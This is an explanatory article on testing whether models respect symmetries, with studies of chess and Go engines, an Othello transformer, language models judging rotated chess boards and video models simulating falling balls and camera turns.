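| Extrinsic | No | Not considered | 4 |

A printed 6 becomes a 9 after a half turn, so a classifier that gives both images the same label must get one of them wrong. Wang and colleagues compared an ordinary convolutional network with one that had all eight symmetries of the square built in. On printed digits, the ordinary network recognised 95 percent of the 6s and 96 percent of the 9s, while the symmetric network recognised 63 and 76 percent. The ordinary network would fail a half-turn test on these digits, even though it classifies them more accurately. The symmetric network exceeded its theoretical limit of a 50 percent average on the two digits because in some fonts a turned 9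 differs slightly from a 6.

Whether a symmetry holds can depend on the task as well as the scene. Wang and colleagues trained a simulated robot on two tasks involving coloured blocks. In one, it had to stack a triangle on a cube, so mirroring the scene should mirror the robot's movements. In the other, it had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The red cube still belongs on the left when the scene is mirrored, so a robot that mirrored its movements would put the blocks on the wrong sides. On mixtures of the two tasks, the success rate of a control network with built-in mirror symmetry closely followed the theoretical limit of 0.5 + 0.5c, where c is the share of stacking tasks. An ordinary network's success rate hardly depended on the mixture.

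### Inputs that never occur

*On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) describes extrinsic equivariance, in which the transformation moves inputs outside the range that the model encounters. A person who knows how a 4 was turned upside down still reads it as a 4. A classifier that misreads the upside-down 4 hasn't learned the symmetry as a general rule, but it may recognise every 4 it encounters in use. This fits the earlier finding that networks often fail to extend a learned symmetry to unfamiliar data.

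Imposing an extrinsic symmetry can help a network learn, but it can also make the network worse at its task. In another version of the sorting task, Wang and colleagues gave the left side of the workspace one of five shades of grey and the right side one of five others, so a mirrored scene never occurred. A network with built-in mirror symmetry could tell left from right only by learning the shades, and it succeeded 71.5 percent of the time. An ordinary network without this symmetry could distinguish the sides directly, and it succeeded 99.5 percent of the time.

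The lone water molecule is a different case, because it was outside the model's training data in every orientation. A tester interpreting a failure should therefore check how closely both the original and the transformed input resemble the training data.

### Errors in perception and in the test

Many world models first convert an image into a description of the scene, then predict how the scene will change. An error in reading the image can look like an error in the prediction. In the turned version of the ball example, the ball is at (−1, 2) and the push is (0, 3), so the model should predict (−1, 5). If the model misreads the turned photograph and places the ball at (−1, 1), it will add the push and predict (−1, 4). It then fails the test even though it applied the right rule for how a push moves the ball.

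Something similar may have happened to M3GNet, one of the older potentials that Hänseroth and Dreßler tested. A crystal can be described using different repeating cells, and the choice should not affect the energy per atom. M3GNet scored only 0.29 on a probe that included a slanted cell. It should have passed, because its formula uses only nearby atoms. Hänseroth and Dreßler suspect the cause is the code that lists each atom's neighbours.

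The tester can also assume the wrong change to the output. Positions, velocities and forces reverse direction under inversion, but angular momentum doesn't, because it is the cross product of position and momentum, and the two reversals cancel. For a position of (1, 0, 0) and a momentum of (0, 1, 0), the angular momentum is (0, 0, 1). After inversion, the position is (−1, 0, 0) and the momentum is (0, −1, 0), but the angular momentum is still (0, 0, 1). If the tester expected it to reverse, a perfect model would appear to have an error twice as large as the angular momentum. Rotation tests wouldn't reveal the mistake, because angular momentum rotates like any other vector. Physicists call such quantities pseudovectors, and some potentials have to predict outputs that involve them, such as how electrons shield an atomic nucleus from a magnetic field.

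### Tracing a failure to its cause

Before attributing a failure to the model, the tester can apply the test to answers known to be right. If these fail too, either the domain lacks the symmetry or g′, the transformation applied to the output, is wrong. Sometimes a different g′ corrects the test. For printed digits, a half turn swaps 6 and 9 and leaves 0 and 8 unchanged, so a test on these four digits is valid if it requires the labels 6 and 9 to swap, but not if it requires every label to stay the same.

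When right answers are hard to obtain, the tester can check the test on a simple model known to have the symmetry. Hänseroth and Dreßler used the Lennard-Jones potential, a formula for the energy of two atoms at a given distance. It describes real materials poorly but passed their symmetry probes almost perfectly, so the probes themselves were not causing the failures. They then made the energy depend on a fixed direction in space. This changed the energies by an average of 0.024 eV per atom, and the formula failed the rotation probe. A different alteration, which depended only on distances, changed the energies by 0.089 eV per atom, and the formula still passed. The probe was therefore detecting the asymmetry rather than inaccuracy in general.

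*How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* provides another check on g′. It splits a model's output into parts by how each part responds to rotation and inversion, and measures the size of each. If a tester has assumed that an output reverses under inversion but nearly all of it stays the same, the assumption may be wrong. The model could instead have learned the wrong behaviour, and comparing its output with known right answers should show which is the case.

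If the test is valid, the next step is to find out whether the asymmetry matters. The tester can average the model's predictions over the group, as Langer and colleagues did, and see whether the results of interest change. The failures may also occur mainly where the model is already unreliable. In one model that classifies particle tracks in a detector, rotation changed the labels of only a few segments, mostly in fine structures that the model classified poorly anyway.

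To test for a perception error, the tester can give the model the true positions instead of an image. If the failure disappears, the model had misread the image. If the model accepts only images, the tester can ask it to report the current state before it predicts anything. An error in that report doesn't come from the prediction step.

To check whether a model failed because the transformed inputs were unfamiliar, the tester can retrain it with some transformed inputs and test it on others. If it then passes, its architecture could represent the symmetry, but it had not learned the symmetry from its original training data. This may be true of the ball model that trained only on pushes to the right. A quarter turn is a symmetry of the table, and the model receives the positions as numbers, so the failure isn't a perception error. The model's rule is wrong for the table in general, but it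 gives the right answer whenever the push is to the right.

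## What have symmetry tests found in game-playing systems?

The rules of a board game are exact, so a tester can prove which symmetries a position has. Fluri and colleagues used chess to show how to check a model's consistency when nobody can reliably check its correctness. They chose it because top chess programs play so much better than people that no person can reliably tell whether a program has valued a position correctly, but even an amateur can tell that a position and its mirror image should have the same value.

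### Which chess positions have which symmetries

Chess has fewer symmetries than its square board because of pawns and castling. A quarter turn would send the pawns sideways, and a half turn would send them backwards. Castling requires the king to start on the fifth file from the left, and a left–right reflection puts it on the fourth. The pieces' other moves look the same after any turn or reflection of the board.

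Swapping the players is a symmetry of every chess position. To apply it, the tester reflects the board from top to bottom, changes the colour of every piece, exchanges the castling rights and gives the move to the other side. The pawns still advance towards the opponent because their colour and position have both changed. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) work out which symmetries each kind of position has in *Beyond Accuracy*.

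| Kind of position | Symmetries | Size of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Swapping the players | 2 |
| No castling rights | Also left–right reflection | 4 |
| No castling rights and no pawns | All eight turns and reflections, with or without exchanging the colours | 16 |

The tester also has to know which player the program scores positions for. Swapping the players should reverse the sign of the score if the program always scores for White, but leave the score unchanged if it scores for the player about to move.

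### Turned boards in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that combines a neural network with a search. The network estimates the value of a position and suggests promising moves, and the search uses both to decide which continuations to explore. Fluri and colleagues tested a 2023 version of Leela and let it examine 400 nodes, or positions in the search, for each evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play. Each evaluation gives the expected outcome for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

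Positions without pawns are rare in master games, so the researchers generated 200,000 artificial ones. Each side had the same four pieces, and neither side could castle. The researchers applied seven board symmetries to each position and recorded the largest difference in evaluation. They tested swapping the players on 400,000 middlegame positions from a database of master games.

They also ran two consistency checks that aren't symmetries. If a player has only one legal move, playing it shouldn't change the expected outcome. Playing the engine's recommended move should hardly change it either.

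| Check | Positions | Evaluation differs by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Swapping the players | 400,000 | 0.4% | Less than 0.01% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |

Leela was consistent most of the time, but rotating or reflecting the board changed its evaluation by more than 0.5 for about 180 positions.

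Leela's failure rate in the first row of the table is higher than a single comparison would give, because each position had seven chances to fail. If the researchers compared each transformed board with the original, the average failure rate per comparison could be as low as 20.2/7, or 2.9 percent, at the 0.05 threshold. The artificial positions were also unlike most of Leela's training data, which comes from games it played against itself. A fairer test would reflect master-game positions from left to right once neither side can castle, since these positions are more familiar and can keep their pawns.

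### Why swapping the players is an easy test for Leela

Leela's low failure rate for swapped players comes largely from how it encodes the board. The network receives 112 eight-by-eight grids of numbers, called planes. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), twelve planes mark the current positions of each type of piece for each colour. Others record earlier positions and castling rights, and one shows which side is to move.

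Leela Chess Zero's official network description gives the number of input planes but not the board's orientation. The code of lczerolens, a research library for Leela networks, lists the current player's pieces first and flips the board from top to bottom when that player is Black. A member of Leela's online forum, replying to Balaz (2020) in *Input planes for neural network*, likewise wrote that the networks always train from White's perspective. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes a similar orientation towards the current player in AlphaZero, which inspired Leela.

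Suppose White is to move and has a queen on d1. Swapping the players gives Black a queen on d8 and makes it Black's turn. The encoding then flips the board, so in both inputs the player to move has a queen on d1. The other pieces and the castling rights also match. If the tester also swaps the earlier positions, or leaves them out, the two inputs differ in only one of the 112 planes, which contains zeros when White is to move and ones when Black is.

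The network therefore passes mostly because the symmetry is built in. It only had to learn that this one plane doesn't affect the value of a position. A network could still get this wrong, because White moves first and tends to score better, so the plane may correlate weakly with results. Release notes quoted in *Lc0 soon to support chess960* describe an even stricter option for Leela, a training format meant to give trivially equivalent positions the same input.

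Rotating the board or reflecting it from left to right moves the pieces to different places in the input. The encoding does not account for these symmetries, so testing them reveals more about what the network learned.

### More search and targeted search

Fluri and colleagues used the recommended-move check to measure how search affects consistency. With a single node, which amounts to using the network without search, the evaluation changed by more than 0.5 in 3.2 percent of positions. With 400 nodes, that share fell to 0.03 percent. Increasing the search from 400 to 3,200 nodes reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. At the 0.05 threshold, for example, the failure rate fell from 19.5 to 6.5 percent.

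They didn't repeat the full comparison for turned and reflected boards, but they tested one sample with 1,600 nodes. The evaluation differed by more than 0.05 for 15.0 percent of these positions and by more than 0.5 for 0.05 percent. At 400 nodes, the figures were 20.2 and 0.09 percent.

These results make it harder to use chess engines as evidence about learned world models. Programmers wrote the rules of chess into the engine's search, so Leela's network doesn't have to learn how a move changes the board. Some of the engine's consistency comes from that code. To find out how well the network itself respects a symmetry, a tester should turn the board and compare evaluations at a single node.

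The researchers also searched for failures with a genetic algorithm. It started with 1,000 random boards without pawns and favoured those whose evaluation changed most when the board was rotated 180 degrees. It then exchanged pieces between these boards, altered them slightly and repeated the process for up to 20 generations. Random sampling had found differences above 0.75 in 0.01 percent of positions. The algorithm found them in 0.09 percent on its first run, and in 0.2 and 0.08 percent on two repeats. One repeat found a difference greater than 1, which is half the scale.

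The algorithm found fewer small differences than random sampling did. Only 8.5 to 8.9 percent of its positions exceeded the 0.05 threshold.

### Stockfish and unfinished calculations

Fluri and colleagues ran the same checks on Stockfish, an engine with a different search method. They tested one version that evaluated positions with a neural network and another that used a formula written by experts. Each version searched enough positions to match Leela's playing strength.

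Turning or reflecting the board changed the evaluation by Stockfish's neural version by more than 0.5 in 1.8 percent of positions, and by its formula version in 0.4 percent. Swapping the players caused changes that large in 0.9 and 0.2 percent, respectively. These figures aren't directly comparable with Leela's, because Stockfish more readily reports a win or loss as certain, which exaggerates the differences. But they show that two programs of about equal strength can differ in consistency.

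The formula evaluates positions less well, so the version that uses it needed much more search to match Leela. When the researchers gave it only as much search as the neural version used, its failure rate for rotated and reflected boards rose from 0.4 to 6.9 percent. They consider this slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation.

Later work on Stockfish also suggests that many symmetry failures come from searches that stop too early. According to Hu and colleagues, Méndez and colleagues tested the engine on more than 40,000 positions and found that it violated every symmetry they tried. Martin and colleagues reproduced these violations under the original conditions, including a search depth of ten half-moves. They found the engine much more consistent with deeper searches, positions from real games and other versions of Stockfish.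 They also report that every position has a depth beyond which the differences disappear.

### Go programs with and without enforced symmetry

Unlike chess, which has pawns and castling, Go has rules that stay the same under all eight rotations and reflections of the board. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) built reflection symmetry into its network through shared weights, which cut the number of parameters about eightfold. *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) instead ran its network on all eight versions of a board and combined the results. Both methods are designed to make a program pass a symmetry test regardless of what its network has learned about Go.

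AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, used the board's symmetries in both training and play. Its training data included eight symmetric versions of every position, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). During play, it put each board into a randomly chosen orientation before the network evaluated it, according to *Switchable Lightweight Anti-symmetric Processing (SLAP) with CNN Outspeeds Data Augmentation* (2023).

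The random orientation can hide an asymmetry in the network. Suppose the network values a position at 0.6 when the board is upright and at 0.4 in the other seven orientations. The program picks one of the eight at random whichever one the tester supplies, so it gets 0.6 one time in eight and 0.4 otherwise. The average is 0.425 for all eight boards, even though the network isn't invariant. A tester would have to turn off the random step to detect this, and even then the data augmentation would make a pass less informative.

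AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). These games lack most of the symmetries of Go, so its developers neither augmented the training data nor turned the boards during search. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero still played Go slightly better than AlphaGo Zero. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using symmetry, because the training also differed in other ways. For example, AlphaGo Zero switched to a new network only if the new one won at least 55 percent of its games against the old one, while AlphaZero updated its network continually.

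AlphaZero's strength shows that a program can master Go without enforced symmetry, but not that its network learned the symmetry. If its self-play games tended to start in one corner, it could become very strong there and still misjudge the same opening in another corner. The developers of the 2019 program, who mention a similar concern, found that combining all eight orientations helped in the early game, since some games start in a different corner. Comparing AlphaZero's raw evaluations of the eight versions of a board would show whether it had learned to treat them alike.

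The best-known consistency tests in Go use a looser kind of equivalence than symmetry. Lan and colleagues (2022), cited by Fluri and colleagues, added stones that shouldn't matter, looking for boards that a person or a stronger program would consider equivalent to the original but that lead a strong Go program into mistakes. These tests can reveal serious errors, but they rely on the examiner's judgement that the added stones are irrelevant, whereas the equivalence of a rotated board follows from the rules.

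### "Mine" and "yours" in Othello networks

Leela's developers wrote an encoding that describes the board from the mover's side, but a network can also learn one. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied a transformer that had learned to predict legal Othello moves from lists of earlier moves, without being shown a board. They found that linear probes could read the state of each square from the transformer's activations when the categories were "mine", "yours" and "empty", but did much worse with "black", "white" and "empty".

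This encoding suits Othello because the same rules determine both players' legal moves. A network that represents discs as "mine" and "yours" can use one computation for both colours. The finding is therefore evidence that the network learned the symmetry between the players, but it concerns the network's internal representation and doesn't show that its predictions respect the symmetry exactly. It also doesn't show whether the network treats rotated boards alike.

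A tester could check this by rotating or reflecting every move in a game and comparing the network's predictions, but only four of the eight board symmetries are valid. Othello starts with two white discs on one diagonal of the central squares and two black discs on the other. Only the identity, the half turn and the two diagonal reflections leave this arrangement unchanged. A quarter turn swaps the colours, and since Black always moves first, the turned game would start with an illegal move.

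The simplest test in Othello uses the first move. Black can play c4, d3, e6 or f5, and the four valid symmetries map these moves onto one another, so a network that respects the symmetries must give all four the same probability. If one of them was more common in its training games, a network that predicted those games accurately would fail the test even if it had learned the rules. A test of the rules should therefore compare which moves the network predicts to be legal. In Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe on Othello, networks learning a new task often treated even identical boards differently, which is a reason to doubt that a network would pass on every board.

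### Language models as chess evaluators

Hu and colleagues tested six language models in late 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model received a chess position as a line of text and had to estimate its value in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). The researchers used 500 pairs of positions for each transformation and counted a pair as consistent if the two estimates were within 300 centipawns of each other, about the value of a knight or bishop.

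All six models failed when the researchers rotated positions without pawns by 180 degrees, giving consistent results on only 1.6 to 10.6 percent of pairs. Left–right reflection was easier. DeepSeek Chat was consistent on 76.0 percent of pairs and GPT-5.1 on 73.2 percent. Reflection reverses the order of the squares within each row of the text, while rotation also reverses the order of the rows.

The models often misread the turned boards. They declined to evaluate 1,367 of them, or 46 percent of all attempts, compared with 355 of the same boards before the turn. In 818 cases, they reported more than one king on one side, although every board had one king of each colour. In most turned positions, the white king stood near the far end of the board, where a black king usually stands in the text. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models rely on surface patterns in the notation rather than the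 geometry of the board.

This explanation fits the mistakes, but the models may have misread the positions rather than misjudged them. The researchers also described ordinary opening positions in plain language, listing the square of every piece. GPT-5.1's estimates matched those it gave for the usual notation in 97.4 percent of cases. Describing the turned boards the same way would show whether the models can evaluate them without having to decode the notation.

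The positions may also have contributed to the failures. The researchers created them by playing random moves and removing the pawns, so they were unusual even before they were rotated. In 223 of the 500 pairs, the original position also had castling rights that the rotated one lacked. But the researchers kept only pairs that Stockfish valued within 80 centipawns of each other, so the lost rights can't easily explain differences of more than 300. Five of the six models answered without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to models that work through a position step by step.

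The study's averages can mislead because the researchers had to leave out pairs with a missing answer or a claimed checkmate. GPT-5.1 had the largest mean difference on turned boards, 2,531 centipawns, compared with 997 for DeepSeek Chat, but its mean covered 366 pairs and DeepSeek Chat's only 32. Of all 500 pairs, GPT-5.1 was consistent on 14 and DeepSeek Chat on 8.

### What a rare large inconsistency means

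A superhuman engine's playing strength serves as a sensitivity control for symmetry tests, because an engine that ignored its input and gave every position the same value would pass the tests but play badly. When a superhuman engine gives two equivalent boards very different values, at least one of the values is wrong, but this doesn't show that the engine relies on surface correlations throughout.

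Search can turn a slight asymmetry in the network into a large difference in evaluation. Suppose a position contains a forced checkmate that starts with a surprising move. On the original board, the network rates this move just high enough for the search to explore it, and the evaluation rises to nearly 1. On the turned board, the network rates the move slightly lower, so the search uses its 400 nodes on other moves and the evaluation stays near 0. This can happen even when both searches follow the rules correctly.

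We would expect a network that respects the symmetry approximately to show many small differences and a few large failures. This pattern is evidence against the engine using an exactly symmetric rule to evaluate positions, but an approximate world model can be good enough for superhuman play. The errors can still matter in a game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 percent and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0 because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

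When a system evaluates two equivalent boards very differently, a tester can learn more by having it search both further. If the evaluations converge, the first search was probably too short. If they stay far apart, the network may have a blind spot that search doesn't easily correct, and the tester can look for similar positions to find out how far it extends.

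## What have symmetry tests found in video models?

A video model takes a picture, a text prompt or both and generates a clip of what happens next. Developers increasingly present these systems as world models. Their physics is hard to test because a generated clip has no known scale of length or time. If a ball takes too long to fall, gravity may be too weak, the scene may be larger than it looks, or the clip may be in slow motion. A tester can avoid this problem by comparing two events in the same clip, because the unknown scales then cancel.

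### Two balls in one clip

Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, asked video models to drop two identical balls at the same moment from different heights. A ball that starts at rest and accelerates at a constant rate g falls a distance h = ½gt² in time t. Both balls have the same g, so

t₁²/t₂² = (2h₁/g) / (2h₂/g) = h₁/h₂.

Under the scaling symmetry of a constant force, a ball that starts four times as high should take twice as long to land. Measuring in pixels instead of metres multiplies both heights by the same number, provided that the balls are equally far from the camera. Counting frames instead of seconds does the same to both times, so neither change affects the ratios. The value of g also cancels, so a model that simulates the moon's gravity could pass the test.

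The same clip allows a second check, based on a vertical shift. When the lower ball lands, the higher one should have fallen the same distance, because up to that point its motion is the same, only shifted upwards. The two checks detect different errors. Balls that fell at a constant speed would pass the second check but fail the first, because falling from four times the height would take four times as long.

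The researchers used 3D graphics software to make starting frames for 75 scenes with one ball and 50 with two, placing the balls 0.5 to 4 metres above the ground. Each model received a frame and a prompt describing the drop, then generated about two seconds of video. Tracking software followed the balls in each video. The six models were Veo 3, Hunyuan, two sizes of Wan (5 and 14 billion parameters) and two sizes of Cosmos (2 and 14 billion).

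### Slow falls and unequal falls

At face value, the balls in the one-ball clips fell far too slowly. Average gravity ranged from 1.51 to 2.27 m/s² across models, compared with 9.81 on Earth and about 1.6 on the moon. Stating the height, the size of the ball and the strength of gravity in the prompt didn't reliably help. It raised the average for Wan 5B from 1.81 to 2.06 but lowered it for Veo 3 from 2.27 to 1.63.

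Correcting each model's timing by a single factor left gravity varying widely between clips, so slow motion was not the only error. Using 30 scenes, Thozhiyoor and colleagues calculated that falls took between 2.12 and 2.77 times as long as they should have, depending on the model. They then divided each model's fall times in the other 45 scenes by that model's factor. Average gravity rose to between 9.39 and 13.85 m/s², but individual clips from Wan 5B still ranged from 1.76 to 49.15 m/s². A separate correction for each scene, estimated from other runs of that scene, narrowed the range for Veo 3 to between 5.45 and 21.10 m/s² but left Wan 5B between 2.77 and 54.95 m/s².

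Slow motion can't explain why two balls in the same clip fall at different rates, even if each clip is slowed by a different amount. The table shows the higher ball's lag, which is the number of extra frames it took to fall as far as the lower ball fell before landing. The correct lag is zero, and a negative lag means the higher ball fell faster. The clips ran at 24 frames per second.

| Model | Mean lag (frames) | Range |
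|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 2B | −2.77 | −35 to 23 |
| Cosmos 14B | 4.03 | −36 to 30 |
| Veo 3 | 6.71 | −42 to 28 |
| Wan 5B | −4.22 | −35 to 30 |
| Wan 14B | 2.22 | −14 to 16 |
| Wan 5B with adapter | −0.95 | −8 to 4 |
| Wan 14B with adapter | 0.14 | −5 to 3 |

The mean lags understate the problem because positive and negative lags cancel. The researchers conclude that larger models can be less physically accurate than smaller ones, but their evidence is mixed, since Wan 14B had a smaller mean lag and a much narrower range than Wan 5B.

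The adapter in the last two rows is a small set of extra weights, which the researchers trained on 100 correct clips of a single falling ball. It raised average gravity in Wan 5B from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s², about two thirds of Earth's. The lags also shrank, although the training clips never showed two balls. They shrank partly because a fall takes only a little over half as long when gravity is 3.6 times as strong, so the same relative error covers fewer frames. But shorter falls can't fully explain why the range for Wan 5B shrank from 65 frames to 12.

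The researchers take this as a sign that the adapter learned gravity in general rather than memorising single falls. However, the training and test heights came from the same range, so a model that had learned the fall time for each height in that range would also get the two-ball ratio right. Drops from 8 metres would be a better test. The researchers also report that cubes slid down slopes more realistically with the adapter. This is stronger evidence for a general rule because the training clips contained no slopes, but it comes from only 12 scenes.

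### Looking away and back

Turning a camera changes the view but not the scene. The tester usually doesn't know what lies outside the first frame, so they can't easily say what a model should show after a turn to the right. But a turn to the right followed by an equal turn to the left brings the camera back to its starting direction, and so does a full turn of 360 degrees. If nothing in the scene has moved, the model should end with the view it started from. The full turn is a stricter test because the model can't pass by showing its earlier frames in reverse.

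If something in the scene is moving, the view should be different when the camera returns. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests such events. In one scene, the camera turns away as a cat is about to jump onto a bed, and the cat should be on the bed when the camera returns. A model that stored a still picture of the room would fail this test, but it would pass one that only checks whether the original view reappears.

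The researchers generated 9,600 videos with 23 models. The cat or other subject of the event left the view and came back clearly enough to judge in only 2,073 of them. This happened in 1 to 13 percent of the videos from models that took camera instructions only as text, mostly because those models kept the subject on screen. A return test that scored every video would credit them with remembering a subject that had stayed in view. Gen3C, which builds a stored 3D record of the scene from existing footage, brought the subject back in 73 percent of its videos.

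A vision-language model scored the returns that could be judged by answering yes-or-no questions about each video. The score is the average probability it gave to the desired answers. The three models with the most frequent returns scored between 0.616 and 0.664 for the state of the returned subject. The models did worse on objects that had changed in place, for example by folding or tipping over, than on objects that had moved. Gen3C scored 0.711 after moves and 0.559 after changes in place. Lu and colleagues explain that a record of where surfaces were can't supply a change it never captured.

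Models also lose scenes on longer journeys. In *WorldProbe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent steer the camera through worlds generated by ten models, in 164 test cases lasting up to three minutes. They looked for moments when the camera was near a place it had visited at least eight seconds earlier, and had a vision-language model rate how well the views agreed. They estimated the camera's position from the generated frames rather than from the commands, because a model that turned the camera too far would otherwise seem to have forgotten the scene. This estimate may be unreliable when a scene changes between visits.

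Average ratings ranged from 3.78 to 6.53 out of 10. After the camera briefly turned away, models often kept the rough layout but lost fine texture. When the camera came back from a new direction, they often generated an entirely different scene.

### Does image quality predict consistency?

In the *WorldProbe* results, image quality is almost unrelated to memory. A version of WorldPlay had the best image quality but the third-lowest memory rating, 4.16. Across all ten models, the correlation between the two published scores is about −0.17, which is close to zero for so few models.

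Lu and colleagues likewise conclude that visible quality only weakly predicts the returned state. This holds for how clean the pictures are, but getting the visible part of an event right is a fairly good predictor. One of their measures penalises cuts, disappearing objects and distorted shapes. Its correlation with the score for the returned state, calculated from their published results, is about 0.35. Two other measures assess whether positions and actions are right while the subject is in view, and their correlations with the scores after its return range from 0.60 to 0.79.

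*WMEval* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same actions in a physics simulation and in six interactive world models, and found a similar gap. The models often kept good image quality and responded to the controls but got the spatial relations between objects wrong.

### Small changes that should flip the outcome

A model can pass some of these tests without using the details that decide what happens next. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlipTest, a benchmark that checks whether models respond to those details by making small changes that should reverse the outcome. In one pair of starting frames, a cube rests near the edge of a desk. Its centre of mass is 2.9 cm inside the edge in the first frame, so the cube should stay, and 2.9 cm past the edge in the second, so it should fall.

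The first level of the benchmark has 300 such pairs, half simulated and half based on real or realistic scenes. They cover 25 tasks, including balls that just fit or don't fit through a pipe, seesaws and stacks of books. Each of the 11 video models received one frame at a time and a prompt that named the possible outcomes. Two vision-language models then judged which outcome each generated video showed. A pair counts as solved only if both judges find the right outcome in both videos. Random guessing would solve 25 percent of pairs with two possible outcomes, and a model that always shows the same outcome would solve none.

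The best model, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 31.3 percent of the real pairs and 5.3 percent of the simulated ones, for an average of 18.3 percent. No model scored higher in simulation. The comparison with guessing is slightly unfair to the models, because a video also counts as wrong when it is unclear or the judges disagree. But the scores are low mainly because the models usually showed the same outcome for both frames. Among clearly judged pairs, they did so in 72 percent of real pairs and 89 percent of simulated ones.

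When the models did show different outcomes, they had them the right way round in 307 of 362 cases (85 percent) in the benchmark's real scenes, according to the published counts. In its simulated scenes, they were right in 60 of 102 cases, not much better than chance. Real pairs often contain familiar cues, such as a cup that visibly hangs over an edge, while the simulated pairs differ only in the quantity that decides the outcome.

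The second level checks whether the models respond specifically to the boundary between outcomes or to any small change. It uses four simulated frames at equal steps, two on each side of the boundary. For the cube, the first step moves it closer to the edge, the second moves its centre of mass past the edge, and the third moves it further out. Only the second step should change the outcome. For each model, Luo and colleagues subtracted the rate of flips on the outer steps from the rate on the middle step. The 11 differences ranged from −0.07 to 0.07, and none was distinguishable from zero. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model that answered in words from the same frames, flipped on 61 percent of the middle steps and 15 percent of the outer ones.

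A model might still respond to the boundary but misplace it. To check for this, the third level uses 30 closely spaced frames for each of 16 scenes. The three video models showed the event about equally often on both sides of the boundary, even far away from it. Two vision-language models responded to the boundary but tended to predict the event slightly too early.

### Reading the scene or drawing the outcome

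The video models might predict the right outcome but be unable to draw it. To test this, Luo and colleagues put the outcome in the prompt, for example by stating that the box tips over the edge and falls. Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 then solved 73.7 percent of pairs, up from 18.3 percent, and every other model also improved. Only one judge scored these videos, which makes the scoring more lenient, but using one judge would have raised the model's original score on real pairs only from 31.3 to 34.7 percent. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the prompt.

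The models can often draw the right outcome when it is stated, but they don't work it out from the frame. Stating the outcome means the model no longer has to read the positions or apply the physics, so this experiment doesn't show which of the two fails. A further experiment suggests that reading the positions is harder. An AI agent that wrote code to measure the image solved 93.3 percent of the real pairs and got more than 99 percent of the closely spaced frames right. When a similar agent also ran a physics simulation, the simulation changed its answer in only 4 of 761 cases. These results show that the frames contain enough information to work out the outcome, but the agent uses a different model, so the video models may also fail for other reasons.

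### Passing with a fixed outcome

Six of the 11 models made the cube fall in both frames of the pair described above. Such a model could still do very well on an invariance test. If it made every cube fall, mirroring the picture would never change the outcome, so it would pass without using the edge's position.

The mirror test would be harder to pass this way on a seesaw, because mirroring swaps "left end down" and "right end down". In one FlipTest pair, Cosmos3-Super tipped the seesaw to the right both times. If it also tipped the seesaw to the right in the mirrored scenes, it would fail the mirror test. Mirroring every FlipTest frame would allow both tests on the same scenes.

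### Adding symmetry through training

Some developers have tried to make video models more consistent by teaching them the symmetry directly. Models for autonomous driving often train on footage from a few fixed cameras on each car. They can't generate the view from a position between two cameras because they have no real footage from there to train on. *SymRegFlow*, by Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), creates substitute footage by estimating the depth of each point in the videos from two neighbouring cameras, then redrawing both videos from the position in between. Both redrawn videos are incomplete and somewhat distorted.

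The model then trains on each substitute separately, with a penalty when its two predictions of the same view differ. The penalty discourages it from copying errors that occur in only one substitute.

Ye and colleagues tested the method on 30 driving scenes, at the midpoint between two cameras. They used the Fréchet video distance, which compares statistical features of generated and real videos and is lower when the videos are more alike. The distance was 158.62 for *SymRegFlow* and 231.95 for the best of four other methods. In a smaller experiment with four scenes, adding the penalty reduced a measure of disagreement between views from 0.338 to 0.266. Too strong a penalty made the videos worse, with the Fréchet distance rising from 499 to 702 at 40 times the best weight.

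The penalty can't correct an error that both substitutes share, and consistency tests can't detect such an error. If both depth estimates place a lamp post a metre too close, the two predictions can agree perfectly on the wrong position.

### Building symmetry into memory

Lillemark and colleagues built the symmetry into the architecture instead. Their model stores what it has seen in a map. When the agent moves or turns, the map shifts or turns by the same amount in the opposite direction, so each object stays in the right place relative to the agent. The map also has several layers that drift at different velocities. An object that moves out of view can therefore keep moving in the layer that matches its velocity.

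In the first test, handwritten digits drifted across a canvas that was larger than the model's view. The models received 50 frames and had to predict the next 150, although they had trained to predict only 20. The mean squared error was 0.0018 for the model with the moving map, and 0.169 and 0.211 for two video diffusion models, which generate frames by removing noise. The map model's error rose to 0.033 without the drifting layers, and to 0.132 without the adjustment for the agent's own movement.

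The second test used a simulated 3D room with moving blocks. Over 210 predicted frames, the map model had an error of 0.0015, about a tenth that of the best competing design. The results may not carry over to ordinary video, because these simulated worlds are simple and the model has exact information about how each action moves the agent.

### What the added symmetry hides

These methods can make video models more useful, but they also make some symmetry tests less informative, as data augmentation and built-in symmetry do elsewhere. The penalty in *SymRegFlow* targets nearly the same property that a test of camera consistency measures, so a better score on that test mainly shows that the training worked.

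In the model with the moving map, turning left and then right always shifts the stored contents back to where they started. A return test can reveal errors in how the model fills the map or draws pictures from it, but it gives little evidence of whether the model learned that rooms persist.

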